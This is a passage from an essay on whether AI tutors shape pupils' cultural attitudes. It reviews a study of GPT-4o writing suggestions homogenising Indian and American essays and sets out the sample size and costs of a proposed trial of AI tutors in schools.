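The risk depends on more than the subject taught. Rori can hold open conversations about a pupil's goals in mathematics and ways of learning, which could include assumptions about ambition or whom to ask for help. A builder could restrict an English tutor to grammar exercises. But pupils who have learned to use Copilot for English can go on to ask it about their families when no teacher is present and no researcher is collecting data.

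### Indian writers with American suggestions

The closest evidence that a model's style passes to its users comes from adults in India and the United States. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans from Prolific, a website for paid online tasks. They randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with suggestions from GPT-4o. The rest wrote unaided.

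Each person wrote at least 50 words in English on a favourite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The model suggested up to ten words at a time, which the writer could accept by pressing one key. Its instructions included the essay topic but not the writer's country, so the suggestions were its default output. It first suggested pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

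About 53% of the text in the Indians' essays came from the model, compared with 42% for the Americans. The average similarity in meaning between Indian and American essays, on a scale with a maximum of 1, was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. The Indians' writing also moved more towards the Americans' unaided style than the other way round, though both shifts were small.

They then trained a simple program to tell which country a writer came from. It was right 90.6% of the time for unaided essays and 83.5% for those written with AI. For emails, its accuracy fell from 82.9% without AI to 60.0% with it. Always naming the larger group would have scored about 55% in both cases, so the program could hardly tell which country the AI-assisted emails came from. The email result is the most striking, because an email about leave need not mention any food or festival that reveals the writer's country.

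The content changed as well. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI described the worship of the goddess Lakshmi, while those who used AI wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The AI-assisted details are accurate, but they could describe a festival almost anywhere.

There is less evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Three Indians with AI named sushi as their favourite food, and none without it did. If those three essays had been distributed at random among the 60 Indians, all three would have been in the AI group about 21% of the time. The statistics for similarity also look stronger than they are, because the main test treated 6,960 pairs of essays as separate evidence although they came from only 118 people.

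Agarwal and colleagues did not measure lasting belief. They studied essays written while the AI suggestions were on the screen, and did not ask participants to write again a week later without AI. A person may accept the suggestion "family and friends" to finish sooner and still think of Diwali as a religious festival. The participants were also adults, and 85% of the Indians had a degree, so a 12-year-old pupil might react differently.

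After writing the essays, the participants answered a questionnaire about their values. The researchers used it to check that the Indians and Americans differed, which they did on eight of ten values. Because AI suggestions were assigned at random, comparing the Indians who got them with those who didn't would have tested whether the suggestions changed their values in the short term, but the researchers do not report this comparison. With 36 people in one group and 24 in the other, it could have reliably detected only a very large difference, of at least about 0.7 standard deviations.

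They do cite earlier research by Jakesch and others, in which people who wrote with a model that favoured one side of an issue shifted their views towards that side. So co-writing can influence opinions as well as wording, at least with such a model. An AI tutor usually conveys its assumptions less directly, and the effect would have to last long after the lesson to count as a change of worldview.

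### A trial that could find out

A suitable trial would have three groups. The first would use an unmodified AI tutor. The second would use the same model with local examples, facts and circumstances added to its instructions, as builders in Ghana have tried for lesson plans. The third would have no AI tutor but would spend the same hours on supervised study with ordinary books, so that extra study time couldn't explain any difference in results.

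The comparison between the two tutors matters most, because both groups would use the same model for the same number of hours. If the groups' attitudes diverged, the local instructions would be the likely cause. A difference between the default tutor and no tutor would be harder to interpret, because pupils whose English improved might, for example, read more foreign websites and change their views as a result.

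Researchers would measure attitudes before the programme, right after it and a year later. They could ask pupils how important obedience is in a child, how much a science class can learn from local farmers, and how strongly they identify with their country and their community. Pupils could also handwrite an ending to the story about the eldest daughter, and teachers could mark it without knowing each pupil's group. The researchers should choose one main outcome in advance, since on average one in twenty unrelated measures will look significant by chance.

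They should also read a sample of the conversations to check that the two tutors gave different advice. If the advice was nearly the same, similar attitudes among the two groups of pupils at the end would not show that a tutor's outlook is harmless. A change in attitudes would not be bad in itself. Parents might object if pupils came to despise farmers' knowledge, but be pleased if fewer pupils thought beatings were acceptable.

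The number of pupils depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. China's new politics textbooks shifted views by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, so 0.1 is a sensible target. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

This number applies if researchers assign pupils one by one, as they did in Benin City, where some pupils without a place got into the sessions anyway. Assigning whole classes would reduce this mixing but require more pupils. With classes of 40 and a correlation of 0.1 within a class, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, which raises the number to about 7,700 pupils, or 193 classes, in each group. The three groups together would need about 23,000 pupils.

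Several choices would change this total.

- Attitudes measured at the start predict those at the end. If the correlation between them is 0.5, adjusting for it cuts the number needed by about a quarter.
- If researchers test all three pairs of groups and apply a stricter threshold to each, they need about a third more pupils.
- If the smallest effect worth detecting is 0.05 instead of 0.1, they need four times as many.

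Dropout raises the required sample size only slightly, because the number of classes matters more than the number of pupils in each. If a quarter of the pupils are missing after a year, the trial would need 204 classes per group instead of 193. This holds only if the missing pupils resemble those who stay, so the team should budget for tracing pupils who change schools.

A trial of this size is feasible. It would need 193 schools if each contributed one class to each group. According to *Brazil Tested EduTech AI in Schools Before Buying. Will Gates?* (Vota, 2026), economists randomised 178 public schools in Brazil to test Letrus, an AI tool that gives feedback on essays. Comparing classes within schools would remove many differences between neighbourhoods, although pupils from different classes might share the tutor.

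The Benin City programme cost about $48 per pupil for six weeks. At that price, tutoring the 15,400 pupils in the two tutor groups would cost about $740,000, excluding the surveys. At Rori's marginal cost of about $5 per pupil, the total would be about $77,000, although a tutor for open-ended writing might cost more to run.

Keeping the third group away from chatbots for a year may be harder than paying for the trial, because researchers could record pupils' use at home but could hardly forbid it. If 30% of the third group used a similar assistant at home as much as the default group used theirs, the measured difference between the two groups would shrink by 30%, and the trial would need about twice as many pupils to detect it.

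A ministry could start by adding attitude questions to the next trial that measures learning. A trial that tested as many pupils as the one in Benin City could detect a shift in attitudes of about 0.2 standard deviations, the upper end of the effects found for China's textbooks, but probably not a smaller one.
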